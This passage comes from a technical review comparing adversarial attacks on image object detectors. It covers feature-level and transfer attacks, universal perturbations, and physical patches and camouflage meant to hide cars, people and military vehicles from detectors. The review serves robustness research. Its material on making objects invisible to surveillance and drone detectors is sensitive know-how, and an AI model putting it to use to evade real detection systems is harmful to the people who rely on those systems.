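Here $L$ is the set of layers, $F_l$ holds the features of layer $l$, $\Delta_l$ holds the gradients from the third operation, and $\odot$ multiplies the two value by value. A feature value matters in this sum if it is large and the score is sensitive to it. A layer that doesn't affect the detection of a particular car has a gradient of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. MFA can therefore adapt to the car's size without a formula for it.

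YOLOv3 predicts boxes from three layers with different resolutions. Chen and colleagues attacked them separately and together, and measured how often ten other detectors then missed or mislabelled a car they had previously found:

| Layers attacked | Average success on ten detectors |
| --- | --- |
| Fine only | 79.8% |
| Medium only | 84.1% |
| Coarse only | 64.9% |
| Two layers (average over pairs) | 85.0% |
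| All three | 91.7% |

Using all three layers raises the success rate by 7.6 points over the best single layer. The choice of score matters about as much, since success fell to 84.6% with objectness alone and 83.9% with class probability alone.

Chen and colleagues also printed the pattern and stuck it on a 1:32 scale model of a car. In 144 photographs, the average share of correct detections across the ten detectors fell from 96.9% to 32.8%. The photographs cover three distances, but the paper does not split the results by distance.

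### Multi-scale attention maps

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Physical Attack against Object Detection with Separable Attention*, also camouflage a simulated car, but they weight locations using attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a detection depends on. To compute a layer's map, they take the gradient of the strongest detection's score, average it over all positions to get one weight per channel, sum the channels using those weights, and set negative values to zero.

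Their attack computes such maps for several randomly flipped, resized and shifted copies of the image. It then reverses each transformation on the resulting map, so that all the maps line up with the original image, and averages them. Spatial Alignment solves the same problem by moving the labels along with the image instead. The attack then resizes the maps from different layers to match and adds them. It changes the camouflage to lower the average attention on the car and raise it on the background.

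With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, this lowered a Faster R-CNN's average precision from 89.1 to 20.6. FCA, which attacks the detector's final output, lowered it only to 62.1. But FCA did slightly better on Deformable DETR, a transformer detector (63.7 against 68.0).

Zhang and colleagues use several layers because the attention on a small object can vanish in a single layer. They could have tested this with their images, which show the car at five distances from 10 to 50, so the farthest car should appear about a fifth as wide as the nearest. However, they don't report scores by distance or compare one layer with several. Their ablations cover the transformations and the parts of the loss. Against Faster R-CNN, suppressing attention on the car was far more effective than raising it on the background (28.2 vs. 70.7, where lower means a stronger attack). Against SSD, raising attention on the background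 was more effective (20.8 vs. 26.6).

Chen and colleagues criticise this kind of attention map for averaging the gradient over each channel, which hides differences between positions. Attackers can instead learn the location weights during the attack. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025) reports that this improved results by up to 30.6% over versions without attention.

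### Do feature attacks favour some objects?

*Gradient-guided hierarchical feature attack for object detector* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier feature attacks handle objects of different sizes badly because they favour low-resolution feature maps and objects with low scores. Its attack, GHFA, also weights features by gradients. To balance the attack across feature maps, it adds gradient scaling and receptive field scaling (a value's receptive field is the area of the image that can influence it).

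The preference for low-resolution maps is surprising because, with ResNet-50's counts, a plain sum would favour the finest map. Receptive fields may explain this preference. A value on a coarse map depends on a large area of the image, so its gradient reaches many more pixels than the gradient of a value on a fine map.

An attack that weights features by the gradient of the score, as MFA does, can give extra weight to low-scoring objects because of the function that turns a raw score into a probability $p$. The derivative of the usual sigmoid function is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an object detected with 50% confidence and 0.0475 for one detected with 95%. All else being equal, the first object would get about five times the weight of the second.

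These two preferences may partly cancel out, because coarse maps mostly serve large objects, whereas detectors are often less confident about small ones. Scores by object size would show whether the corrections help with small objects, large ones or both. Wang and colleagues report that GHFA transfers better than six other attacks on nine detectors, with a lead of 2.4% over the runner-up. They also tested it on a commercial online detection service.

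### Several scales or shared features?

There are two plausible reasons why attacking several layers works. First, small objects depend on fine maps and large objects on coarse ones, so an attack on both affects more objects. Second, many detectors use the same or similar backbones, so damage to a backbone's features carries over to other detectors whatever the scale.

Attacking each layer separately and scoring the results by object size could distinguish the two explanations. If coverage is the reason, the fine layer should work best on small objects and the coarse layer on large ones, and an attack on all layers should nearly match the better layer at every size. If shared features are the reason, the layer whose features the detectors have most in common should work best at every size.

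MFA's ablation reports results for each layer separately but does not break them down by object size. The medium layer did best, and Chen and colleagues favour shared features as the explanation. They suggest that fine layers do not yet represent objects, while coarse layers are too specific to the surrogate. But the medium layer may also have suited the size of most cars in the images.

The same experiments show that the choice of features matters at a given scale. When Chen and colleagues attacked the layer just before the fine detection layer, success was only 57.1%, 22.7 points lower than when they attacked the detection layer itself. This drop is three times the gain from using all three detection layers instead of the best one. FCA reached 75.2% in this comparison without attacking intermediate features, about the same as the average single layer (76.2%). Attacking features therefore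 doesn't guarantee better transfer, and attacking a poorly chosen layer can be less effective than attacking the final output.

Ding and colleagues always used OSFD's full loss and never removed a stage, so their experiments don't test how coverage of the surrogate's stages affects the attack. Their results on two target detectors are still informative. YOLOF uses feature maps at a single level, so it has no separate maps for small and large objects. With a Faster R-CNN surrogate that had a ResNet-101 backbone, OSFD cut the score of YOLOF, which has a ResNet-50 backbone, from 59.1 to 0.1. YOLOX combines several levels, as the surrogate does, but has a different type of backbone, and its score fell only from 71.7 to 14.4.

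This suggests that a similar backbone matters more for transfer than similar scale handling. The result doesn't show that one stage would have been enough, since the loss includes the level that YOLOF uses. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also suggests that backbone similarity matters. Its perturbations transferred between detection and segmentation models with the same backbone architecture, and between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

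There is some evidence that combining scales also helps attacks on classifiers. *SMP-Attack* (2025) compared an attack that uses image patches at several granularities with four versions that each use only one, and the combined version transferred best from both surrogates. An attack on a classifier doesn't have to cover small and large objects the way an attack on a detector does, so coverage can't be the whole explanation. Combining scales may work partly as another form of averaging, which makes the perturbation less dependent on any one feature of the surrogate.

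Chen and colleagues' test set would allow a more direct check for detectors. It has 3,000 images of the car from different angles and distances, and they have already trained a separate pattern for each layer. Sorting their results by the car's size in the image would show whether the fine layer's pattern works best when the car is far away and the coarse layer's when it is near.

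## How do these attacks compare on the VOC and COCO benchmarks?

Most published scores come from papers that introduce an attack, and their authors choose the competing attacks and the settings. Liang and Pun provide the most useful comparison for the question of resizing. They ran each attack twice, once with the original boxes and once with boxes that move with the image, changing nothing else. They attacked 5,000 COCO validation images at 640 × 640 pixels with a budget of 10/255 and ten steps, then scored ten detectors.

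### Four attacks on COCO

Liang and Pun used the same four classifier attacks as in their segmentation test. DEM averages over several resized and padded copies, SIA applies a random transformation to each block of the image, BSR shuffles and rotates blocks, and I-C, their own earlier attack, combines noise, block shuffling and resizing.

Without an attack, the ten detectors average 40.15 on AP50:95. Each cell below gives the average after the attack, first with the old boxes and then with aligned ones.

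| Attack | YOLOv5s as surrogate, all ten | YOLOv5s as surrogate, other nine | YOLOv8n as surrogate, all ten | YOLOv8n as surrogate, other nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEM | 10.82 → 3.85 | 11.80 → 4.27 | 12.63 → 6.89 | 13.87 → 7.65 |
| SIA | 12.18 → 2.85 | 13.36 → 3.16 | 12.80 → 5.02 | 14.13 → 5.58 |
| BSR | 21.08 → 5.60 | 22.19 → 6.14 | 20.29 → 6.87 | 21.58 → 7.57 |
| I-C | 27.16 → 4.81 | 27.99 → 5.26 | 26.17 → 6.07 | 27.30 → 6.70 |

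Liang and Pun's averages cover all ten detectors, so they mix one white-box result with nine transfer results. Leaving out the white-box result raises the averages by 0.3 to 1.3 points and doesn't change the order of the attacks.

With the old boxes, DEM, the only one of the four attacks that just resizes and pads, comes first on both surrogates. With aligned boxes, SIA comes first on both, while DEM falls to second with YOLOv5s and to last, by less than a tenth of a point, with YOLOv8n. DEM's lead with the old boxes seems to come from moving objects less than the other attacks do, which makes the errors in those boxes less harmful. Resizing may still be useful, since I-C also resizes and gains the most from alignment, but resizing alone is not the best of these transformations once the boxes are aligned.

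Every attack in the COCO table uses transformations, so the table doesn't show how much any of them adds to plain momentum. None of the attacks was designed for detectors. Liang and Pun ran each attack with its official settings, so the attacks may average different numbers of gradients per step.

### One detector that resists

The averages hide a large difference between targets. These are the scores after aligned SIA with YOLOv5s as surrogate:

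| Target | No attack | Aligned SIA | Share of score kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 33.70 | 1.31 | 4% |
| YOLOv12-l | 50.85 | 3.10 | 6% |
| RT-DETR | 51.90 | 5.73 | 11% |
| SSD | 24.92 | 10.59 | 42% |

SSD is the least accurate of the ten detectors on clean images, yet it keeps by far the largest share of its score under attack. Its small input size may be the reason. Liang and Pun used the SSD from PyTorch's vision library, which resizes every image to 300 × 300 pixels. This shrank their 640-pixel images to 0.47 times their size, which probably blurred away much of the perturbation. Faster R-CNN, FCOS and RetinaNet from the same library, which enlarge such images to 800 pixels, kept almost none of their scores.

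SSD is also the only target on which aligned DEM was the strongest of the four attacks, and it was the strongest with both surrogates (9.77 with YOLOv5s and 8.25 with YOLOv8n). This would be expected if averaging over image sizes helps a perturbation survive shrinking. But SSD is also the only one of the ten detectors with a VGG backbone, and that, rather than scale, could explain its resistance. Testing the same attacked images on versions of SSD with larger inputs would help separate the two explanations.

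### OSFD and its rivals on VOC

Ding and colleagues compared OSFD with five other attacks on 2,000 VOC images at 800 × 800 pixels, with a perturbation budget of 5/255 and 200 steps. Four of the five attack the detector's features. NRDM pushes features away from their clean values, FDA suppresses those above the average across channels and amplifies those below it, and NAA and RPA weight features by estimated importance. TOG instead raises the detector's training loss. Ding and colleagues added momentum and DIM's random resizing to all five.

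The scores are the mean AP50:95 of the seven detectors other than the surrogate.

| Attack | YOLOv3 as surrogate | VFNet as surrogate | Faster R-CNN as surrogate | Mask R-CNN as surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TOG | 37.3 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 12.3 |
| NRDM | 27.2 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 12.3 |
| FDA | 32.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 43.7 |
| NAA | 31.6 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| RPA | 29.4 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 10.9 |
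| OSFD's loss with DIM | 15.0 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Full OSFD | 11.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 5.4 |

OSFD performs best with every surrogate, and its loss accounts for more of the lead than its object-aware augmentation does for three of the four surrogates. With YOLOv3, for example, the loss improves on the best rival by 12.2 points when both use DIM, and replacing DIM with the full augmentation adds another 3.2. With Mask R-CNN, the loss adds only 2.4 points and the augmentation adds 3.1.

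The ranking of the rival attacks depends heavily on the surrogate. FDA is the best of them when the surrogate is VFNet or Faster R-CNN, but it barely transfers from Mask R-CNN, which has a Swin transformer backbone here. Even the Mask R-CNN surrogate itself still scores 8.8 under FDA. Ding and colleagues attribute FDA's trouble on YOLOv3 to negative feature values, which make the average across channels a poor threshold. Swin features can also be negative, so this explanation may apply to Mask R-CNN as well.

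TOG's poor results may be partly due to misaligned boxes. Its loss depends directly on the boxes, and Ding and colleagues don't mention moving them when DIM resizes the image. If the boxes stayed in place, the misalignment that Liang and Pun correct affected TOG but not OSFD, whose loss contains no boxes. The comparison may therefore overstate the advantage of attacking features. Liang and Pun call OSFD's results remarkable but don't run the attack on COCO, so neither paper compares OSFD with an aligned attack on the detector's output.

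The averages also depend on the choice of targets. With Faster R-CNN as surrogate, the four of the seven targets that have a ResNet-50 backbone average only 0.2 under full OSFD, while the other three, YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN and YOLOX, average 9.0. OSFD would have looked considerably weaker if fewer of the targets had been ResNets.

### AugTrans on both datasets

Pandey and colleagues tested AugTrans at a budget of 5/255, using a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone as the surrogate. The table compares its AP50:95 with that of its closest rival.

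| Target | COCO, AugTrans | COCO, rival | VOC, AugTrans | VOC, rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv5s | 2.06 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 18.0 |
| DETR | 2.8 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 20.4 |
| DINO | 5.4 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 29.1 |

These are large leads, but the paper is inconsistent about where the 8.6 comes from. Pandey and colleagues credit it to an attack by Shi and colleagues in the results, but when they argue for their design, they credit it to T-SEA, which resizes images without regard to the objects in them. The figure probably belongs to Shi and colleagues, because the paper's list of rivals includes them but not T-SEA. T-SEA also normally places a visible patch on each object, which would make it an odd comparison for a perturbation of 5/255.

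The mistake matters because Pandey and colleagues use the lead over T-SEA as evidence that using information about the objects, rather than varying the transformations, makes AugTrans transfer well. Without a T-SEA score, they don't have that evidence. Comparing AugTrans with Shi and colleagues' attack can't replace it, because the two attacks may differ in other ways.

The 18.0 on VOC also warrants caution because it appears both as the rival's AP50:95 with two different surrogates and as AugTrans's own AP50. This could be a coincidence.

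AugTrans's lead on VOC varies more with a smaller surrogate, a Faster R-CNN with a MobileNet backbone. AugTrans reduces YOLOv5s to 8.1, compared with 18.0 for the rival attack, but SSD only to 26.1, compared with 28.4. A newer version of Faster R-CNN drops to 30.2 under AugTrans and 41.6 under the rival.

Pandey and colleagues also compare AugTrans with several recent attacks and report an average drop in mAP of 53.0 on VOC and 35.8 on COCO over three one-stage detectors. Most of the other attacks are universal perturbations, which apply one pattern to every image. AugTrans has an easier task because it computes a new perturbation for each image, so its lead here is weak evidence for the value of resizing.

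AugTrans is weaker than BFDA on transformer detectors, which BFDA was built to attack by disrupting their attention maps, but stronger on Mask R-CNN and slightly stronger on YOLOX. BFDA lowers DETR's score to 1.2 and DINO's to 1.8, while AugTrans lowers them to 5.8 and 6.8. AugTrans lowers Mask R-CNN's score to 11.0 and YOLOX's to 21.4, compared with 16.2 and 22.2 for BFDA. The DETR and DINO scores for AugTrans here match neither its COCO nor its VOC results above, so the settings must have been different.

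Results on VOC vary widely by category. On YOLOv5s, AP50 falls to zero for bicycles, birds, chairs, dining tables and trains, but is still 66.7 for sheep. Pandey and colleagues suggest that the varied texture and soft shape of animals protect them, though birds are a counterexample. Object size doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way either, since trains usually fill much of a photograph and birds often don't.

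### From convolutional to transformer detectors

The results so far are mixed for transformers, and they come from papers promoting their own attacks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) instead tests existing attacks on the same seven detectors, all trained on COCO, using images from VOC 2007. The table shows the percentage of AP50 that each target lost. EBAD, which aims to make detectors mislabel objects, had a budget of 30/255, far larger than OSFD's.

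| Target | Backbone | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | EBAD from YOLOv3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 39.0 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 53.9 |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 12.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 (white-box) | 17.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 4.5 |

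OSFD also works well outside its own paper. With YOLOv3 as surrogate, YOLOX lost 84% of its score in both Ding and colleagues' test and this one. But OSFD's changes to the image are more visible than its budget suggests. Winter and colleagues measured visibility with LPIPS, which compares two images by their features in a neural network and matches human judgement better than the largest pixel change does. OSFD scored 0.19, while EBAD with a budget of 10/255 scored 0.11.

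Winter and colleagues conclude that modern attacks don't transfer well to transformer detectors, which is broader than their OSFD results support. Under OSFD, DETR, a transformer detector, lost about nine tenths of its score, and Mask R-CNN, which has a transformer backbone, lost at least 77.6%. Only DINO resists OSFD, and it differs from the others in several ways, including its very large backbone and the highest clean score of the seven.

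The backbone seems to matter more than the detector's design. DINO lost 40.2% when the surrogate was Mask R-CNN, whose Swin-T backbone is a smaller version of DINO's Swin-L, but only 15.4% when the surrogate was Faster R-CNN. (The paper's text gives DINO's largest loss as 27.3%, overlooking the Mask R-CNN result.) Pandey and colleagues' DINO had a ResNet-50 backbone like their surrogate's, and AugTrans reduced its score to 5.4 on COCO. The attacks and datasets differ, but a transformer design evidently doesn't protect a detector whose backbone resembles the surrogate's.

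### AFOG and the effect of resizing

AFOG, the attack from *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* that learns where to concentrate its perturbation, works on transformer detectors directly. The paper reports white-box results for twelve of them on COCO, with a budget of about 8/255 and ten steps:

| Detector | No attack | AFOG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 |
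| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 |
| EVA, over a billion parameters | 62.1 | 12.2 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 |

DINO with a Swin-L backbone is therefore easy to attack for someone who has its weights. The resistance it showed in Winter and colleagues' benchmark was only to attacks transferred from other models.

The paper also claims an 82.7% improvement over the next strongest attack on Swin, based on 7.3 for AFOG and 42.3 for GHFA, the gradient-weighted feature attack described in the previous section. But AFOG is a white-box attack, while GHFA was a transfer attack with no access to the target. The two results also come from different papers, and GHFA used twice the budget and five times as many steps.

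Winter and colleagues considered AFOG for their benchmark but dropped it after testing how resizing affects its attacks. AFOG resizes each image before attacking it. At that size, the attacked images reduced DETR's AP50 to 13.23. When Winter and colleagues resized them back to their original dimensions, DETR's AP50 rose to 66.56, compared with 80.3 for the benchmark's DETR on clean images. Resizing therefore reversed about four fifths of the drop in AP50, even though the attack used a budget of 30/255 and had full access to the model.

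AFOG doesn't average over image sizes, so its failure fits the idea that an attack must be optimized over several sizes to survive resizing. But Winter and colleagues don't report the same before-and-after scores for OSFD, which does resize images during the attack, so the test shows that resizing can ruin a strong attack but not whether averaging over sizes prevents this.

### How the ranking differs from that on classifiers

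*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* tests many of the same transformations on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-50 surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The first column of numbers below averages its success rates on the seven other undefended classifiers, and a higher rate means a stronger attack. This average excludes the surrogate and the defences, which the paper's published averages include. The other two columns repeat the AP50:95 of Liang and Pun's nine target detectors with YOLOv5s as the surrogate, and a lower value means a stronger attack.

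| Attack | Success on classifiers | Detectors, old boxes | Detectors, aligned boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BSR | 84.5% | 22.19 | 6.14 |
| SIA | 81.0% | 13.36 | 3.16 |
| DEM | 76.4% | 11.80 | 4.27 |

With misaligned boxes, the order on detectors is the exact reverse of the order on classifiers. Alignment puts SIA first but leaves BSR behind DEM. (With YOLOv8n as surrogate, BSR and DEM are nearly tied.)

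BSR may do worse on detectors than on classifiers because it cuts objects into pieces. The surrogate detector may not recognise half a dog as a dog, and its gradients are then of little use to the attack. A classifier needs to recognise only one object, and it can often do so from the pieces. The white-box scores fit this explanation. Aligned BSR and I-C, which both shuffle blocks, leave YOLOv5s with 0.71 and 0.79, while DEM and SIA leave it with 0.08 and 0.03.

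Part of the difference also comes from the choice of classifiers. Four of the seven are vision transformers, on which DEM does much worse than BSR. On the three convolutional classifiers, BSR averages 94.4%, DEM 91.1% and SIA 90.0%, which is close to a tie. Most of Liang and Pun's detectors are also convolutional.

The review does not cover I-C. Liang and Pun describe it as usually the strongest of the four on classifiers. On detectors with aligned boxes, however, it ranks third when YOLOv5s is the surrogate and second when YOLOv8n is the surrogate.

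### Two missing comparisons

The same classifier tests include SIM, the best-known "scale-invariant" attack. It reaches 48.5%, compared with 50.9% for DIM and 34.3% for momentum alone. But in the tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier, SIM led DIM by more than 20 points with Inception v3 as the surrogate. So it isn't settled, even for classifiers, whether scaling intensity (SIM) works better than resizing (DIM).

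None of the detector comparisons by Liang and Pun, Ding and colleagues, Pandey and colleagues, or Winter and colleagues includes SIM. SIM would be a good control in Liang and Pun's experiment because it averages several gradients per step but needs no alignment. If it did as well as aligned DEM with the same number of copies, the benefit of resizing would probably come from the averaging rather than the change in size.

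These comparisons also don't include separate scores for small, medium and large objects, so they don't show whether alignment helps most on small ones, as predicted earlier. The standard COCO evaluation code prints these scores along with the overall one, so an attacker who uses it can check this without extra computation.

### Why scores from different papers don't line up

It is tempting to rank all these attacks by the score they leave behind, but the conditions differ too much:

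| Test | Images | Budget and steps | Surrogate | Image size | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned attacks | 5,000 from COCO | 10/255, 10 steps | YOLOv5s or YOLOv8n | 640 × 640 | AP50:95 |
| OSFD | 2,000 from VOC 2012 | 5/255, 200 steps | Four detectors | 800 × 800, padded | AP50:95 |
| AugTrans | 5,000 from COCO, 5,823 from VOC 2012 | 5/255, 160 steps | Mainly Faster R-CNN | Not stated | Mainly AP50:95 |
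| 2026 benchmark | VOC 2007 test set | Differs by attack | Three detectors | Differs by attack | AP50, as a relative loss |

On COCO, aligned SIA from YOLOv8n lowers YOLOv5s's score to 0.41, and AugTrans from Faster R-CNN lowers it to 2.06. The first score is about a fifth of the second, but SIA had twice the perturbation budget and a surrogate from the same family as the target. AugTrans had 16 times as many steps, though that probably doesn't make up for its smaller budget. When Liang and Pun varied these settings, increasing the steps from 10 to 50 changed little, while raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 steadily strengthened the attacks.

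Before any attack, YOLOv5s scores 38.85 on COCO in Liang and Pun's paper and 32.6 in Pandey and colleagues' paper. This gap of about 6 points is larger than the difference between the two attacks.

The same stated budget can also allow different amounts of change to an image. Winter and colleagues found that ε strictly limits the total change in EBAD but limits only the change at each step in CAA, an attack that exploits which objects tend to appear together. OSFD with a setting of 5 changed some pixel values by 7.

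The same attack can affect two detectors with the same name very differently. Winter and colleagues found that TOG lowered the AP50 of the YOLOv3 that comes with TOG's own code from 78.72 to 1.88. It lowered the AP50 of the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a widely used library of detectors, only from 75.84 to 59.47.

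## Can one pattern work on objects of every size?

Most attacks in these benchmarks compute a new perturbation for every image, whereas a universal perturbation reuses one pattern. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical method, which computes the gradient for each image in a set in turn, updating the same perturbation each time and clipping it to the budget ε. A patch is also reused across images, but it covers only part of each image, usually on an object, and is not limited by ε, so people can see it.

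A patch attached to an object shrinks with the object as the camera moves away, whereas a universal perturbation is added to the finished image and stays the same size while the objects beneath it vary. Zhang and colleagues list the varying scale of objects among the reasons it is hard to make one perturbation that causes a detector to mislabel objects in many images.

Success on classifiers does not reliably predict success on detectors. *DPatch* (2018) notes that an early patch fooled a classifier regardless of the object's scale, position or direction, but had no effect on Faster R-CNN. It suggests the patch failed because Faster R-CNN classifies about 20,000 regions of different sizes and positions, far more than the patch could influence.

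### What a pattern loses when it shrinks

Suppose a pattern changes each pixel in a row of eight by +8 or −8, and the image then shrinks by averaging neighbouring pixels:

| Stripe width | Full size | Half size | Quarter size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 pixel | +8 −8 +8 −8 +8 −8 +8 −8 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 |
| 2 pixels | +8 +8 −8 −8 +8 +8 −8 −8 | +8 −8 +8 −8 | 0 0 |
| 4 pixels | +8 +8 +8 +8 −8 −8 −8 −8 | +8 +8 −8 −8 | +8 −8 |

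Halving an image's width and height replaces every four values with one. Stripes survive only if they are at least one pixel wide in the smaller image. The result also depends on the resizing method. Software that keeps every other pixel instead of averaging would turn the finest stripes into a slight, uniform brightening of +8.

A camera does something similar when it photographs a distant patch, because each pixel of the sensor collects light from a larger area of the pattern. In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024) optimised patches of 256 × 256 pixels and scaled them to 0.75 times the shorter side of each person's box. If that side is 40 pixels, the patch is 30 pixels wide, and each of its pixels replaces about 73 original pixels.

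One remedy is to design the patch without fine detail. *Towards Robust Physical Adversarial Attacks on UAV Object Detection* does this for drone (UAV) images, using smooth, low-frequency shapes that blur affects less.

### Patches for objects at different distances

*Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images* (2022) tests patches on drone images taken from 25 to 120 metres. In simple camera geometry, an object's apparent width is inversely proportional to distance, so it would look 4.8 times as wide from 25 metres as from 120. The paper's preprint, *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for Remote Sensing Image* (2022), names this range of sizes as one of two main obstacles to a universal patch, along with the large number of objects in each image.

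The solution is to resize the patch by a scale factor before adding it to each training image. The attack sets this factor using the image's altitude label. The size-fitted attacks described earlier resize copies of the whole image slightly, whereas this attack may resize the patch severalfold.

The researchers tested the patch digitally, by inserting it into images, and physically, by photographing real objects that carried it. *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images* reports these success rates, with the digital ones at a confidence threshold of 0.5:

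| Altitude | YOLOv3, digital | YOLOv3, physical | YOLOv5, digital | YOLOv5, physical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25–40 m | 96% | 45% | 49% | 44% |
| 45–60 m | 94% | 73% | 51% | 50% |
| 65–80 m | 95% | 60% | 57% | 50% |
| 85–100 m | 91% | 24% | 61% | 9% |
| 105–120 m | 87% | 12% | 82% | 0% |

(The paper prints the physical rates as 0.45, 0.73 and so on under a percent sign. They make sense only as fractions, since both detectors miss about 1% of objects even without a patch. The table assumes that the two sets of digital results follow the paper's usual order, YOLOv3 first.)

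In the digital test, the patch's success rate falls with altitude on one detector and rises on the other, so the results don't show that small objects are generally easier or harder to hide. In the physical test, the success rate collapses on both detectors above 85 metres. Lost detail is a likely reason, because real photographs add blur and noise that resizing a digital patch may not reproduce. A different confidence threshold can't explain the collapse, because even at 0.1, the strictest threshold in the digital test, the patch hid 80% of objects from YOLOv3 and 29% from YOLOv5 at the highest altitudes.

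Other patches performed less consistently across altitudes. OBJ, the strongest of them on YOLOv3, matched the new patch at 25 to 40 metres, with 97%, but fell to 64% at 105 to 120 metres. DPatch rose from 2% to 78% over the same range. An average over all altitudes would hide both trends.

It isn't clear how much of the new patch's evenness comes from the scale factor, because the ablations never remove it. They vary the loss instead, which combines an objectness term with a second, "detection" term that has a small weight. The ablations also contain an apparent copying error. They list the full loss at 94.5% overall on YOLOv3 at a threshold of 0.5, but the main results give 92.7% at that threshold and 94.5% at 0.6. With the lower figure, the second term adds 3 points instead of 5, which is small given how erratically success varies with the term's weight. At a threshold of 0.1, weights of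 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 give 71%, 81% and 71%.

Another approach builds several scales into the pattern. *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks* (2026) uses a self-similar patch, whose parts repeat the structure of the whole. The large structure should remain visible from far away, even as the small parts blur together. A camera close to the patch may capture only part of it, but that part should still contain smaller versions of the structure. Training also simulates the blur caused by distance. The patch had a high success rate against several detectors in digital tests, and the researchers also tested it in simulated and physical scenes with different lighting, motion and viewing angles.

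*The Vanishing-Truth Patch* (2026) instead optimises one patch over a continuous range of scales. The patch hid objects from three YOLO models on MAR20, a remote-sensing dataset with objects of many sizes.

Bayer and colleagues' test of 28 detectors is less informative about size because each score combines results for people of all sizes. The patch covers a fixed share of each box, which makes the detectors easier to compare. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024) provide a dataset better suited to the question, with vehicles photographed from altitudes of 50, 70 and 90 metres and each image labelled by altitude.

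### One overlay for vehicles at different distances

van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, tested a universal perturbation on videos of military and civilian vehicles. The dataset covers distances from 1,000 to 5,000 metres, and they used those up to 4,500. They first trained a YOLOv3 to detect the vehicles. They then used TOG, with full access to that detector, to make one overlay that hides them all. It had a budget of 8/255 and trained only on vehicles at 1,500 metres.

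The table gives AP50 on daytime infrared video, converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

| Distance | No overlay | With overlay | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 m | 86 | 9 | 90% |
| 2,000 m | 81 | 5 | 94% |
| 2,500 m | 69 | 15 | 78% |
| 3,000 m | 48 | 8 | 84% |
| 3,500 m | 50 | 8 | 84% |
| 4,000 m | 40 | 1 | 99% |
| 4,500 m | 10 | 0 | 100% |

The seven reductions average about 89%, with a median of 90%, and only those at the two longest distances exceed 95%. In the abstract, however, van Lier and colleagues state that the median reduction across distances is above 95%. The 100% reduction at 4,500 metres means little, since the detector scored only 10 there before the attack.

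The researchers trained the overlay at one distance, but they varied the size of the vehicles by randomly resizing the training images to between 75% and 150%. At 150%, a vehicle 1,500 metres away looks as large as it would at 1,000 metres, and at 75% it looks as it would at 2,000. The first two rows therefore cover sizes already included in training. The other five are a better test of unfamiliar sizes, and in those rows the overlay still removed at least 78% of the score.

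The overlay never shrinks, because the attack adds it to the video frame after the camera records the scene. The study therefore shows that one pattern can hide objects of different sizes, but not that a pattern on a vehicle would still work when photographed from 4,500 metres. The sharp drop in effectiveness in the physical drone test doesn't contradict this finding.

The arrangement of the values mattered, as it did for Dense Adversary Generation. Shuffling them lowered the average reduction to 16%, and random noise of the same strength produced a reduction of less than 1%.

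Changing the camera weakened the attack more than changing the distance did. In a related test, van Lier and colleagues trained an overlay on two vehicle types in daytime infrared video. It lowered scores for the other types by 97% on the same kind of video, but by only 39% on night-time infrared and 29% in visible light. Each kind of video had its own trained detector, which may account for some of the difference.

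### Scale and Tile

An overlay can also repeat a small pattern many times. *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2020) adapted universal perturbations to detectors by resizing them or piling up copies. *Texture Re-scalable* (2024) argues that earlier universal perturbations have a fixed scale, so they don't account for the different sizes of objects in an image. It finds that a small repeated pattern fools classifiers more often.

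In *DIB-UAP*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) apply a related idea to detectors. They use a method called the deep information bottleneck to select the intermediate features that matter most to the detector's output, then disrupt those features with a universal perturbation. They report that an added augmentation, Scale & Tile, strengthens the attack on medium and large objects. The full attack transferred to four mainstream detectors on two benchmark datasets.

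If Scale & Tile shrinks the pattern and repeats it, as the name suggests, geometry could explain why larger objects benefit. With tiles 32 pixels wide, any object at least 63 pixels wide and tall contains a complete tile, wherever it is in the image. An object 16 pixels across covers at most a quarter of a tile. Smaller tiles would fit inside smaller objects, but their finer detail would be the first to disappear if the detector shrinks the image.

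### Different effects at different scales

Tan, Cai and Asif (2024), in *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, set out to achieve the opposite of invariance. They made perturbations that have one effect when the image is at half size, another at its original size and a third at 1.5 times that size. For a perturbation $\delta$, the objective is

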